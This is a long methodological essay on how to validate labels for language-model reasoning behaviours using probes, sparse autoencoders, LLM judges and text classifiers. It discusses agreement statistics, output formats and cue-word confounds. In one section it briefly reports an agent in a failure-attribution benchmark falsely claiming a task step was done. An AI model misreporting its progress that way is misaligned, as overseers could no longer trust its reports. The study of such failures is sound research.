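Bogdan and colleagues gave GPT-4o the problem and the whole trace, so it could use later sentences when labelling an earlier one. For example, "Then x would be −3" looks like computing until you read the next sentence, "That can't be right, since x is a length". Their probe used the model's activations, which this kind of language model computes only from the current token and the ones before it, so the probe had no access to the later sentence. Some of its errors may come from this mismatch rather than from a fault in the categories.

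For the same reason, a model's activations for one sentence, such as "So it's 408", also reflect the sentence before it. If a probe on these activations beats a text encoder that reads only the one sentence, the probe's advantage may come only from the extra context. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), which studies predictions about stories, has a fairer design. Its text classifiers read everything up to the exact character where the researchers record the activations, and nothing after it.

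Cutting off the end of a trace matters more for some categories than for others. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, had a model reason about moves on a grid and forced it to choose a move at many points during the reasoning. Its preferred move stopped changing at a median of 49% of the way through. The first half of a trace would therefore often be enough to tell which move the model will make, but a classifier given only that half would miss any checking in the second half.

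### Layers and tokens

A probe that reads one layer misses anything that is easier to read in another. Averaging the layers keeps something from each but hides the differences between them. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) compared ways of using the layers to predict how important a reasoning step is. For most combinations of model and dataset, the best probe was a small neural network that received every layer separately. However, keeping the layers separate multiplies the size of the input and gives the probe more room to memorise.

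The choice of layer can also inflate a score. *Why2Speak* (2026) chooses the layer using only training data, because the layer that happens to do best on the test data will look better than it is. Even a layer chosen this way may not be the best choice for new kinds of data. In *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (2025), a probe that combined layers did slightly worse than one that combined tokens on familiar kinds of data, but significantly better on unfamiliar ones.

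The usual ways to get one score for a sentence from its tokens are to take the average, the maximum or the final token's score. Suppose "Wait" scores 10 on a checking direction and the other 19 tokens in the sentence score 0. The average is 0.5. The maximum is 10, but a single stray token could also produce that. The final token contains information from earlier tokens, but *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) points out that this information is compressed and filtered, and that pooling can recover some of what a single position loses.

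No single input is always best. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, the final token worked best for environmental content and the maximum over tokens worked best for social and governance content. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports that the final token was significantly better than the maximum in 8 of 12 comparisons and never significantly worse. But it fitted the directions at the final token even when it scored them with the maximum, so the result mainly shows that directions fitted at the final token don't transfer well to other tokens.

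A probe's accuracy also depends on which tokens it reads. Okcu and colleagues' probe identified the agent's exact grid position 34.8% of the time from the last three tokens of the prompt, but only 13.1% of the time from the last three tokens of the reasoning.

Rounding errors can cause a poor result. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) first reported that averaging tokens gave scores near chance. The classifier had to compare numbers in the thousands that differed by about 1, but the number format could only store values 8 to 16 apart at that size. The researchers corrected the result by switching to a more precise format.

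### Text against activations

Anyone with the model and the full preceding text can recompute the activations, so in principle the activations add no information. They can still make some information much easier to read. A probe's win over a text classifier therefore shows only that this particular classifier missed something. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* acknowledges this limit for its own comparison.

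Probes that read a model's activations can be much more accurate than text classifiers when a request's wording is misleading. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used a predefined taxonomy of the capabilities a request calls for, and tested classifiers on 220 requests with deceptive surface cues. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B identified the targeted property correctly 79.1% of the time, compared with about 62% for classifiers that used word sequences or text embeddings. A fine-tuned text encoder might have narrowed the gap.

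*Why2Speak* found that probes were only modestly better than a word-frequency classifier before the model reasoned, but much better afterwards. The word-frequency classifier was meant to measure what can be predicted from the prompt alone, while the later activations also reflect the reasoning, so the larger gap shows what reasoning adds to the prompt. A text classifier that read the reasoning might have done as well as the probe.

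Clusters also depend on which distinctions a representation covers in detail. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that clusters based on SAE features were about as accurate as those based on text embeddings, but failed to recover known emotion labels. The paper suggests that an SAE with many features for sadness and few for surprise may separate kinds of sadness before separating sadness from surprise. An SAE with many computing features could likewise split computing into several clusters and group checking with another behaviour.

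### Clusters by approach and clusters by topic

Goudarzi and colleagues use a difference between inputs to support the bold claim that the text of a model's maths reasoning is organised by topic, while its activations are organised by approach.

Eight open models each solved the same 3,800 problems from five collections, ranging from school word problems to competition maths. The researchers ran each solution back through the model that wrote it and took three measurements for each recorded module, or component, of the network:

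a_abs = (1/|R|) Σ ‖h_t‖₁ / d

a_rms = √[ (1/|R|) Σ ‖h_t‖₂² / d ]

ι = a_abs × ‖∇L‖ / ‖θ‖

R is the set of reasoning tokens, h_t is the module's activation vector for token t, d is the length of that vector, and θ is the module's weights. L measures how improbable the model's own solution is under the model, and ∇L is the gradient, which describes how L changes with the weights. The measurements from all modules together form the solution's signature.

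Goudarzi and colleagues compressed each signature to 20 numbers and ran K-means separately for each model and collection. They chose between 5 and 12 clusters by the silhouette, which compares a point's average distance to its own cluster, a, with its average distance to the nearest other cluster, b:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The silhouette score, averaged over all points, is close to 1 for tight, well-separated clusters and close to 0 for overlapping ones. The 40 runs produced 225 clusters, with a mean silhouette of 0.204. On one competition collection, all eight models had five clusters, the lowest number allowed, so fewer clusters might have scored better.

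The two judges, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, found about 80% of these clusters coherent by approach, but few of the controls. In one cluster, the five sampled solutions came from four topics, but all were described as turning the problem into equations and eliminating variables. That description would fit a lot of competition maths, and it fits one of the five only loosely, since that solution counts digits and tests divisibility.

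The researchers then applied the same pipeline to the text of the solutions, using TF-IDF, which counts words but gives less weight to those that occur in most texts.

| Clusters based on | ARI with topic labels | Clusters with over 70% from one topic |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the solutions | 0.38 | 81.8% |
| Activation signatures | 0.10 | 36.9% |

The large difference doesn't establish the conclusion, because the signature records how strongly each module responds but not the direction of the activations. A model could represent algebra and geometry with activations of the same size that point in different directions, and the signature would not distinguish them. Venhoff and colleagues used SAEs, which do take direction into account, and found categories for legal reasoning in most of their models. The low match with topic may therefore come from how the signature summarises the activations,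 and richer activation data might follow topic closely. Solution length could also affect the gradient measurement, because the gradients of different tokens partly cancel when averaged over a long solution.

A cluster can share both a topic and an approach. The school word problems have only one topic label, so all 43 of their clusters automatically count as single-topic, yet the judges found about 90% of them coherent by approach. The judges never graded the text clusters, which might have done just as well. The judges also worked from the text of the problems and solutions, so if they could recognise the approach there, the text contains it, even if clustering by word frequency doesn't bring it out.

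### What a direct comparison would add

Goudarzi and colleagues compare both groupings with topic labels but not with each other. An invented example shows how widely the agreement between the two groupings could vary. Two methods each sort 1,000 solutions, half algebra and half geometry, into two equal groups. Judged by topic, the text method misplaces 190 solutions and the activation method misplaces 340, with the errors spread evenly over the two topics. The ARIs with topic are then 0.38 and 0.10, as in the real data. If all 190 are among the 340, the ARI between the two methods is 0.49, higher than either method's ARI with topic. If the two sets of errors don't overlap, it is about 0.

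Calculating this ARI for each of the 40 combinations would show whether the two inputs produce different groupings. The judges could also grade the text clusters under the same rules. If about 80% passed, coherence by approach would not be unique to activation clusters.

A stronger test would compare pairs of solutions from the same text cluster, some pairs from the same activation cluster and some from different ones. Judges who didn't know the clusters could say whether each pair takes the same approach. If pairs from different activation clusters differ in approach more often, the signatures contain information about approach that word frequency doesn't.

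### Clusters of wording in SAT-solving traces

Erata, Kouteili and colleagues (2026) also report no comparison of this kind in *Learning How to Cube*. They trained a small language model to help solve Boolean satisfiability (SAT) problems, which ask whether a formula's variables can each be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. The model picks a variable to split the problem on and usually explains its choice in one to three sentences. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted 388 of these explanations into established solving strategies, such as choosing the variable that occurs most often. The categories came from a human scheme, and Claude assigned them by reading the explanations, so neither step used model internals.

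Erata and colleagues clustered 2,000 traces by TF-IDF, with the numbers masked, to see whether wording alone would produce groups similar to the judge's categories. The best silhouette score was only 0.088, and the clusters followed recurring vocabulary, such as "clause frequency" or "setting true". They concluded that the clusters did not cleanly recover the judge's categories.

That is plausible, but a silhouette score measures how well clusters are separated, not how well they match a set of labels. Clusters can lie close together and still correspond to the categories. One cluster of 221 traces stands out for phrases such as "positive negative", which resembles the judge's category for variables that occur in both positive and negative form. A table of clusters against labels might show that this category survives while others don't, but the paper doesn't include one.

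The judge's labels also limit how closely a clustering could match them. On a sample of 50 traces, two human experts had a kappa of only 0.37 with each other, and 0.45 and 0.48 with the judge. Erata and colleagues attribute the low agreement to traces that use several strategies at once. Even a perfect clustering by strategy would disagree with the judge on many of those traces.

### When one field gives the label away

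Deliberately removing part of the input can show what a label depends on. Xu and Gao (2026) did this in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, using a benchmark for identifying which step caused an AI agent to fail. The benchmark's creators made the agent go wrong by adding an instruction to its prompt at one step, and they used that step's number as the label. The labels therefore don't come from model internals or from anyone's reading of the logs.

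Xu and Gao took 311 runs of ALFAgent, an agent that plays a text-based game about household tasks. They trained a logistic regression on the TF-IDF features of single steps and used it to pick the most suspicious of the 30 steps in each run.

| What the classifier read of each step | Errors found |
|---|---|
| All text | 100% |
| Reasoning only | 100% |
| All text except the reasoning | 21.2% |
| The game's response only | 20.6% |
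| The agent's action only | 11.6% |

GPT-4.1 read whole runs and found only 58.8% of the errors. The simple classifier's perfect score is suspicious because the classifier never compares one step with another. In one run, the agent claims that "the book has been accounted for" just after finding an empty drawer. Only the earlier steps show that the claim is false, yet the classifier picked out this step, so it must have used something other than the contradiction. Its largest weights were on ordinary words such as "already", "so" and "now".

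The extra instruction may have changed how the agent wrote, in which case the classifier could infer the annotation from the wording. Xu and Gao also allow that the mistake may be plain enough in the text of the error steps for a careful reader to spot, and their tests don't separate the two explanations. Some steps contain the phrase "repetitive loop", but the classifier still found 98.4% of the errors after the researchers deleted such stock phrases and retrained it.

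The same test would work for behaviour categories. If "checking" means returning to an earlier result, a classifier that reads each sentence alone should mislabel some sentences, such as "So it's 408", because its input doesn't include the earlier result. If it reproduced the source method's labels almost perfectly, that would suggest that the labels depend on something inside the sentence, perhaps its opening word, and that the definition describes them badly.

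Giving a classifier more input can also give it new cues. In all but one of the ALFAgent runs, the recorded reasoning stops right after the error. Xu and Gao fine-tuned language models on whole runs. These models scored at least 99.7%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when the researchers filled in the missing reasoning for the later steps. Judges without this training lost at most 9 points.

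A second benchmark mixes injected errors with natural ones. On it, a classifier that read only the current turn was right on 82 of 163 failures. GPT-4.1, which read every turn so far, was also right on 82, but both were right on only 36 of the same failures. The single-turn classifier found 65.7% of the injected errors and 20.0% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% and 54.5%. Context may explain only part of this difference, because the classifiers also differ in type and the natural errors came mostly from a different kind of task.

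### When disagreement counts against a category

A probe may label a sentence as checking while a text encoder labels it as computing. If the definition of checking refers to earlier results and the encoder was given only the sentence, the disagreement doesn't show whether the category is sound. Before the labels are compared, both classifiers need all the context the definition requires, and the encoder's text must end at the same point as the probe's activations. If the labels then match, the missing context caused the disagreement.

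If the two classifiers still disagree, it can help to look at how often the model corrects itself, since real checking should sometimes lead to a correction. If the model corrects itself after 30% of the sentences that only the probe calls checking, but after only 10% of those that both classifiers call computing, the activations probably carry information that the encoder missed. If the rate is 10% for both groups, the probe's extra checking labels have no visible connection with real checking. The disagreement is evidence against the category's border when both classifiers had the input they needed and neither set of labels predicts anything beyond what the other does.

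This test needs many disputed sentences. In a similar test, *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) predicted where a model would be sensitive to shortcuts in physics problems. Adding activations to the other predictors raised the AUROC from 0.705 to 0.772, but with only 135 groups of problems, the 95% interval for the gain ran from −0.001 to 0.137.

Sometimes the inputs differ because a behaviour appears in the text only after it has begun. Okcu and colleagues found 753 decisions where the reasoning stated a choice explicitly. In almost all of them, the model's choice when forced to pick a move had settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens. A category such as "still undecided" would therefore cover different sentences depending on whether a classifier used the text or the model's forced choices. Both versions could be useful, but they should have different names.

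An SAE category can also keep its members when another probe reads the activations, yet fail whenever a classifier reads the text, even with full context. This is evidence against the category's name more than against the direction itself. The direction might track the model's confidence, like some directions in RISE's reflection region. Researchers could still study it, but a monitor that reads only traces couldn't use it to count how often a model checks its work.

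## How the classifier's output format affects the result

The sentence "Let me redo 17 × 24: 20 × 24 is 480, minus 72 is 408" checks an earlier result by computing it again, so it is both a check and a computation. A classifier that must choose one label can record only one of these functions, while a classifier that answers yes or no for each category can record both. Two classifiers can therefore label the sentence differently even when both detect the same functions.

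### One sentence in six formats

| Output format | Possible record for the example | What can distort a comparison |
|---|---|---|
| One forced label | Checking, or computing | The rule for choosing between labels that both fit |
| Several labels | Checking and computing | How partial matches count |
| Yes or no for each category | Checking yes, computing yes, planning no | Whether the questions share a prompt |
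| Score with a threshold | Checking 8, computing 6; only checking passes a threshold of 7 | Where the threshold lies |
| One label or "none of these" | Checking, computing or none | How "none" counts |
| Labels on spans | "Let me redo 17 × 24" as checking, the rest as computing | Where the spans begin and end |

A scheme that allows only one label per sentence needs a rule for sentences that fit several categories. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* tells the labeller to go by a sentence's primary function, but the labeller still has to decide which function is primary. *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?* (2026) labels single tokens and uses strict priority rules. Digits and arithmetic operators always count as symbolic maths, so "480" gets the same label in a check as in a first calculation.

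Shorter units avoid some of these conflicts. In *Routes of Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5.5 assigns one of six predefined behaviours to each sentence or clause, and every token in the segment gets that label. The median segment has 16 tokens. But splitting helps only when the two functions occupy different words, so it would not help in the example, where the multiplication is itself the check. Counting by token also gives long segments more weight. Segments at the 5th and 95th percentiles have 3 and 47 tokens, so one long calculation can count for more than fifteen short hesitations.

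When a reasoning step serves two functions, allowing several labels lets the classifier record both. *What Makes Good Multilingual Reasoning?* (2026) does this with predefined tags. However, Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object in *HarmThoughts* that assigning several labels to a step conflates distinct behaviours.

Separate yes-or-no questions also keep both, but the answers can depend on whether the questions share a prompt. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reports that GPT-5's annotations changed when it rated several criteria together instead of separately. *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) uses a fixed list of labels for texts and compares asking one question per label with asking for a single structured answer covering all the labels. For a small Gemma model, the F1 for "sad" was 0.51 with separate questions and 0.45 with the single answer, while the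 F1 for "understandable" was 0.96 either way.

A yes-or-no label for a whole trace loses much more information than a count of the sentences showing a behaviour, because most long traces contain some checking. Chen, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Thoughts Tell Who You Are*, tried to identify which of two models had written a trace from the behaviours in it. With a fixed, human-defined set of behaviours, a classifier for two 14-billion-parameter models was right 58% of the time on science questions when given only which behaviours were present, and 87% of the time when given the number of sentences showing each one. But on competition maths, its accuracy was 54% with both formats.

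### What a forced choice hides

A forced label depends on which answers a rater finds reasonable and on how the rater chooses among them. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, model the two separately. Without careless errors, their formula for one item is

O = Fθ

Here θ is the share of raters who would accept each set of answers, F is the probability of picking each answer from each set, and O is the resulting share of each forced label.

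Suppose 30% of raters think the example only computes, 10% think it only checks, and 60% accept both answers. If raters must choose one label and the last group picks at random, 60% of the labels are "computing" and 40% are "checking". If that group always picks "checking", the shares become 30% and 70%, so the majority label changes even though no rater has reinterpreted the sentence. If raters could select every reasonable answer, 70% would select "checking" in both cases.

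This can lead researchers to trust the wrong judge. Guerdan and colleagues compared five commercial language models as judges of toxicity, a category defined by people. The judge that looked best under the usual validation performed 34% worse than the one they selected after allowing for several reasonable answers.

A majority vote also hides ambiguity. If two people label a sentence "checking" and a third labels it "computing", the recorded label is the same as if all three had chosen "checking". *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) uses majority labels when validating its labels for spans of reasoning traces, but adds a soft score to describe the ambiguity. A reclassification test could use such a score to see whether the second classifier disagrees mainly on sentences that people also label differently.

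### Comparing three active categories with one label

Venhoff and colleagues label each sentence with only the strongest of its three active SAE categories, so a second classifier counts as wrong if it picks another active category that was almost as strong.

One fairer measure is top-k overlap, which counts the second classifier's label as a match if it is among the SAE's three active categories. This makes chance matches more common. With 15 equally common categories, a random label matches 20% of the time instead of 7%. One of the published sets has only five categories, so a random label would match 60% of the time. Researchers should therefore compare the overlap with the overlap for shuffled labels. They should also check the size of the third-largest score, because the SAE keeps the top three however small they are.

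Researchers can also compare the classifiers one category at a time. For checking, they rank all the sentences by their SAE score for that category, then measure how well the ranking separates the sentences the second classifier labels as checking from the rest. AUROC summarises this separation without a threshold or any competition between categories. It should use the scores from before the SAE sets all but three to zero, because otherwise most sentences tie. For rare categories, a precision-recall curve is more informative, because AUROC can be high even when most flagged sentences are false alarms.

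If the comparison needs definite labels, the thresholds should be set so that both classifiers label about the same number of sentences. Suppose the SAE labels 250 sentences as checking and a judge gives 400 sentences at least 7 out of 10 for checking. Even if the 400 include all 250, F1 can't exceed 500/650, or 0.77. If a threshold of 8 leaves the judge with 240 sentences, F1 could be as high as 0.98. The results should still include the original counts, since they show that the judge may be using a broader definition.

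Researchers should also choose the thresholds on separate traces. *Development and Benchmarking of a Blended Human-AI Qualitative Research Assistant* (2025) rates text excerpts from 1 to 10 and picks the threshold for each category that gives the highest kappa. This simulates a user adjusting the tool, which is reasonable for software. In a reclassification test, the same method would tune the second classifier to the labels it is supposed to test.

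Scores also vary between runs. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had language models rate each response ten times at a temperature of 0.7, and at least one rating in five differed from the model's most frequent score. These ratings measured overall quality, and ratings of behaviour may be steadier, but a sentence that scores near the threshold could easily change its label between runs.

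### Merging categories

Merging two categories can raise agreement without any change in what either classifier thinks. In the 1,000-sentence example, the classifiers gave the same label to 800 sentences. Another 50 were checking for one and planning for the other. If researchers merge checking and planning, these 50 become agreements, and raw agreement rises from 0.80 to 0.85. The merged category has 400 sentences under the source method and 370 under the second classifier, so

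p_e = 0.60 × 0.63 + 0.40 × 0.37 = 0.526

κ = (0.85 − 0.526) / (1 − 0.526) = 0.68

Kappa was 0.63 before the merger. Other mergers have a different effect:

| Merged pair | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Checking and planning | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Computing and planning | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| Computing and checking | 0.90 | 0.59 |

Merging categories can lower kappa even though it never lowers raw agreement, because it also raises chance agreement. Here, the merger with the highest raw agreement has the lowest kappa because it puts 85% of the source method's sentences into one category.

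Scores from schemes with different numbers of categories aren't directly comparable, and a similar number of categories isn't evidence that two schemes agree. Belkhiter and colleagues support their 13 or 14 step types by citing an earlier finding that 10 to 20 categories represent reasoning mechanisms reasonably well, but two schemes with 14 categories each could still divide the sentences quite differently.

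### The judges behind the published categories

Venhoff and colleagues used three output formats to choose among their SAEs, all with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge:

- Membership: the judge read a category's title and description, then answered yes or no for sentences from inside and outside the category. The score was the average F1.
- Fit: the judge rated from 0 to 10 how well a sentence matched its assigned category.
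- Similarity: the judge rated from 0 to 10 how similar two categories' descriptions were. The score was the share of pairs rated below 5.

The judge doesn't choose between categories in any of these formats. In the membership test, a sentence that both checks and computes can count as a false alarm for checking only because its SAE label is computing. The fit rating has the opposite weakness, because overlapping categories can all receive high ratings. A sentence that gets 8 for checking isn't also rated for computing, where it might have got 9.

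The similarity score compares descriptions, so it can't show whether the categories share sentences. Its cut-off also conflicts with the prompt, which defines a rating of 5 as "somewhat related but distinct functions", because a pair rated 5 doesn't count as distinct.

People repeated these tasks in a set of 400 annotations, which also covered the judge that marked maths answers. Agreement on the behaviour categories was moderate, at 0.45 to 0.52 across two measures, kappa and the correlation r. On well-defined categories, kappa reached 0.80 and r reached 0.92. Venhoff and colleagues attribute the lower overall figures to ambiguous categories, which is plausible, but they give no rule for deciding which categories are well defined. If they decided this after seeing the disagreements, that partly explains the higher figures.

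Two raters can have a high r and still assign different labels. If a person rates four sentences 3, 4, 5 and 6 while the judge rates them 6, 7, 8 and 9, r is a perfect 1. But with a threshold of 7, the judge accepts three of the sentences and the person accepts none.

The naming test, in which a person and a language model titled the same categories, used an even looser format, free text. It covered 15 categories from Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, so it can't have used the published set of ten. In the one outright disagreement, the person wrote "Logical & Combinatorial Statements" and the model wrote "Stating Intermediate Results". Venhoff and colleagues observe that the person tended to describe subject matter and the model the type of reasoning. This may be partly because the model was instructed to identify the cognitive function of the sentences.

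The result of 14 out of 15 counts six partial matches as agreement. Without them, it is 8. To test whether partly matched names pick out the same sentences, researchers could give one copy of a judge the person's titles and descriptions, give another copy the language model's, and have both label the same traces. If the two categories in a partly matched pair are applied to nearly the same sentences, the difference in names is harmless.

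### When no category fits

An SAE like this one has to give every sentence a label, even "Hmm". A second classifier with a "none of these" option will disagree with it on sentences that fit no category, and the agreement score depends on how researchers count those sentences. Suppose the second classifier labels 150 of 1,000 sentences "none" and matches the SAE's label on 750 of the rest. Agreement is 0.75 if "none" counts as a disagreement and 0.88 if researchers drop those sentences. They should report both figures, along with the share of "none" labels.

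Some schemes for labelling reasoning traces include a label for sentences that fit no category. Chen and colleagues had a language model derive categories from the text of the traces and mark sentences outside those categories as "Not in Taxonomy". *What Makes Good Multilingual Reasoning?* has an "unknown" tag for sentences that fit no other tag or are purely stylistic. The frequency of these labels would show how much of a trace the categories cover.

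How often a classifier answers "none" can vary widely between runs. Löwe and Silcock tested their system on 5,500 requests to a digital assistant, 1,000 of which human labellers had placed outside every category. Although both runs could answer "none", one assigned 711 of these 1,000 requests to categories that the system had written from the text, while the other assigned only 109. The difference arose mostly because the first run had created categories for the leftover requests, such as general knowledge and household advice.

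Over three runs, the ARI with the human labels averaged 0.60 (standard deviation 0.229), or 0.89 (standard deviation 0.014) without the 1,000 leftover requests. The main categories were therefore stable, and almost all the instability came from the leftovers. A single score for reasoning categories could hide the same pattern, especially if traces contain a lot of filler.

### Label order and rating scales

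The order of the labels can change a judge's answers. In *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had ten language models rate 200 film reviews on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. They then reversed the numbering, so that 1 meant very positive, and changed the labelled examples in the prompt to match. Depending on the model, between 8.5% and 19.5% of the reviews then received a rating with a different meaning. Random variation doesn't explain this, because the models always chose their most likely answer.

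A format can also be accurate but unstable. When Wang and colleagues replaced the numbers with words in tests on several datasets, accuracy rose by 1.3 percentage points, but the share of ratings that changed when the label order was reversed rose by 59.5 points. The reversal may be especially confusing with words, if "positive" then has to stand for a negative review. Of the prompt and model changes they tested, only using fewer points on the scale consistently improved both accuracy and stability. Like merging categories, this loses finer distinctions.

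Behaviour categories have no natural order, so the size of the effect of list order may differ. Researchers can measure this effect by running the judge twice with the categories listed in opposite orders. If 12% of the judge's labels change, a 20% disagreement with the source method is much weaker evidence against the categories.

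## Testing whether a category is more than a pattern of wording

Two classifiers can agree almost perfectly just because both label every sentence beginning with "Wait" as checking. Neither kappa nor a test with shuffled labels would detect this, because the link between the word and the label is real. To find out whether a category depends on what sentences do or only on how they are worded, researchers have to change one and keep the other fixed.

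### Adding trigger words to ordinary text

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested SAE features that interpretability researchers would normally call reasoning features. To find candidates, they compared 1,000 passages of reasoning text with 1,000 passages of general web text, each 64 tokens long. They took each feature's highest activation in every passage and calculated Cohen's d, the difference between the averages for the two kinds of text divided by the pooled standard deviation. For each combination of model, layer and reasoning dataset, they kept the 100 features with the highest d. Although the features came from model internals, their label "reasoning" came only from comparing two collections of text, which also differ in vocabulary.

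They then looked up the words that activated each candidate most strongly and inserted some of them, typically three, into web text. They tried eight ways of inserting the words, such as putting them at the start or scattering them through the passage, and used whichever had the largest effect. In the 14 main combinations, between 45% and 90% of the candidates responded. Eight further runs, with other models and other ways of ranking the features, widened the range to between 43% and 96%.

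A feature counted as responding if the insertion raised its activation by as little as a fifth of a standard deviation (a d of 0.2). Large effects, with a d of at least 0.8, were less common, occurring in 23% to 66% of candidates in the main runs and in 8% or fewer for two older Gemma models from Google. With 500 passages in each group, an effect of 0.2 would rarely arise by chance, even when researchers pick the best of eight attempts. However, Ma and colleagues compared the edited passages with unedited ones. Inserting unrelated words would show how much of the effect comes from any change to the text.

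The size of the response also depends on whether it is measured by the mean or the median. In one Gemma 3 model, the insertions raised the candidates' mean activation from 416.5 to 549.8, close to the 558.3 they reached on reasoning text. But the median rose only from 26.2 to 68.5, compared with 144.2 on reasoning text. The inserted words seem to have produced some very strong responses but not the typical response to reasoning text.

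### Why an SAE might favour cue words

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect this problem. They model the activations for a piece of reasoning as

h = a v₁ + b g

Here v₁ is the direction of a cue that appears every time, such as "Wait", and g varies at random over n other directions, because the same reasoning can take many forms. The numbers a and b set the strength of each part. Suppose an SAE keeps only the K largest scores. The cue survives whenever its score is among them, but the average share of the variable part that survives is at most

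(K / n) × (2 ln(2n) + 2)

With K = 3 and n = 1,000, this is about 5%. An SAE could therefore keep the word "Wait" and lose nearly everything else that checking sentences have in common.

The proof assumes that the SAE has already learned the right directions and that they are all at right angles to each other. The directions for Venhoff and colleagues' categories are nearly parallel, so the formula doesn't apply to them directly. The proof shows how an SAE could come to favour cue words, but experiments are needed to find out whether a particular SAE does.

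### Counterexamples for the remaining features

Some candidates did not respond to inserted words, and Ma and colleagues examined 248 of these from the main runs. For each feature, Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model, read the words and passages that activated it most and guessed what it detected. Gemini then tried to write two kinds of counterexample:

- Text without reasoning that fitted the guess. This counted if it activated the feature to more than half of its maximum on reasoning text.
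- A paraphrase of a passage that had strongly activated the feature. This counted if the activation fell below 5% of the maximum.

Gemini wrote five of each per round, for up to ten rounds, and could stop once three of each had succeeded. It then judged whether the feature was a genuine reasoning feature, and its answer was no in all 248 cases.

Feature 14872 in Gemma-3-4B-Instruct is an example of the evidence behind these verdicts. One passage that activated it was about sharing 17 candies between two children and included "First, I should consider the division itself." Gemini concluded that the feature detects "I" or "me" combined with words such as "need", "should" and "will". Gemini wrote a counterexample that contained no reasoning, in which someone assembling a bookshelf needs to work out which board goes at the bottom. The feature activated strongly on it. The feature did not activate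 on a paraphrase of the candy problem, which included "17 over 2 makes 8, leaving 1 behind."

This is good evidence that the feature doesn't track mathematical reasoning, but it might still track planning. Someone working out which board goes at the bottom is making a plan, and arguably reasoning too. The paraphrase also changes more than the wording. The original states a next step, while the paraphrase mostly gives a solution, so a planning feature should respond less to the paraphrase. Better counterexamples would use the words without a plan, as in "I need a new coat, and I should have brought gloves", or express a plan without the words, as in "The next step is to divide 17 by 2".

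Other counterexamples are more convincing. Feature 1123 in the same model activated on an account of someone who had "comprehensively filtered the water supply" and "thoroughly inspected the storage tanks". The chores were already done, so there was nothing left to plan. The feature does seem to respond to formal adverbs.

The result of 0 out of 248 is hard to interpret without knowing whether any feature could have passed. Gemini had up to 50 attempts at each kind of counterexample and needed only three successes, so the test shows that a feature can fail but doesn't measure how often it fails on ordinary text. A fine-tuned text encoder might fail the test too. Running the test on a feature that people agree follows meaning would be a useful comparison. Gemini also wrote the examples and gave the final verdict, so people should check at least a sample of its work.

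Ma and colleagues also ran a small steering study, which adds little evidence either way. For each of the three highest-ranked features in one model, they added the feature's direction to the activations at twice its maximum strength. Accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. On the 2024 AIME, it fell from 26.7% to 20.0% and 10.0% for two features and stayed the same for the third. In the abstract, they call these changes "minimal", but that fits only the third feature. The large drops don't show that the other two features matter for reasoning, because such a strong push in any direction might disrupt the model. Steering with random directions of the same size would have tested this.

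The paper limits its conclusions to single features chosen by contrasting two kinds of text. It allows that a feature might respond to both a cue and the reasoning around it, or that reasoning might be spread over many features. Its percentages also can't be applied to Venhoff and colleagues' categories, because those come from averages over whole sentences and were not chosen by comparison with web text.

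The prompt that Venhoff and colleagues used to name their SAE categories asks for descriptions that mention words and phrases common in the examples. The published description of "Algebraic Manipulation Steps", for instance, lists "Substituting" and "Simplifying". An LLM judge that works from such descriptions may agree with the SAE because of these cue words, even when instructed to consider what a sentence does.

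### Asking for a different approach

Goudarzi and colleagues tested wording differently, by changing the prompt and seeing how this affected their activation-based clusters of maths solutions. They gave each of eight models 50 original problems, two paraphrases of each, and a total of 130 requests to use particular approaches, then clustered each model's solutions afresh. If the clusters follow approach, asking for a different approach should change which cluster a solution falls into, but paraphrasing the problem should not.

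The requested approaches fell into at least two clusters for 60% to 96% of the problems, depending on the model. In seven of the eight models, 70% to 84% of the paraphrases stayed in the same cluster as the original problem. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, only 48% did.

These two measures can't be compared directly, because a problem counts as shifted if any of its approach prompts lands in a different cluster from the others, while each paraphrase counts separately. If solutions fell at random into five equal clusters, a problem with two approach prompts would count as shifted 80% of the time, and a problem with three, 96% of the time.

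A fairer baseline is the shift rate that would result if approach prompts scattered solutions exactly as much as paraphrases do. Suppose a share s of the solutions stays in the original cluster and the rest spread evenly over four others. The expected shift rate is then

two prompts: 1 − s² − (1 − s)²/4

three prompts: 1 − s³ − (1 − s)³/16

| Model | Paraphrases that stayed | Observed shift rate | Expected, two prompts | Expected, three prompts |
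|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B-Instruct | 82% | 94% | 32% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 70% | 84% | 49% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 78% | 60% | 38% | 52% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 48% | 96% | 70% | 88% |

The problems had 2.6 approach prompts on average, so the right baseline usually lies between the last two columns. The evidence is strong for Ministral but much weaker for Qwen2.5-14B and Mistral-7B. These baselines treat the prompts as independent, and they would be lower if a few problems accounted for most of the paraphrases that moved.

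Even where the difference is large, it may come from the wording of the solutions. The paraphrases changed the wording of the problem, and a model could give nearly the same solution to both versions, but a request for another approach almost certainly changes the solution's vocabulary. A solution that works through cases will repeat "case 1" and "case 2", while an algebraic one will use phrases like "let x be" and "substitute". Clusters based entirely on vocabulary could therefore pass this test.

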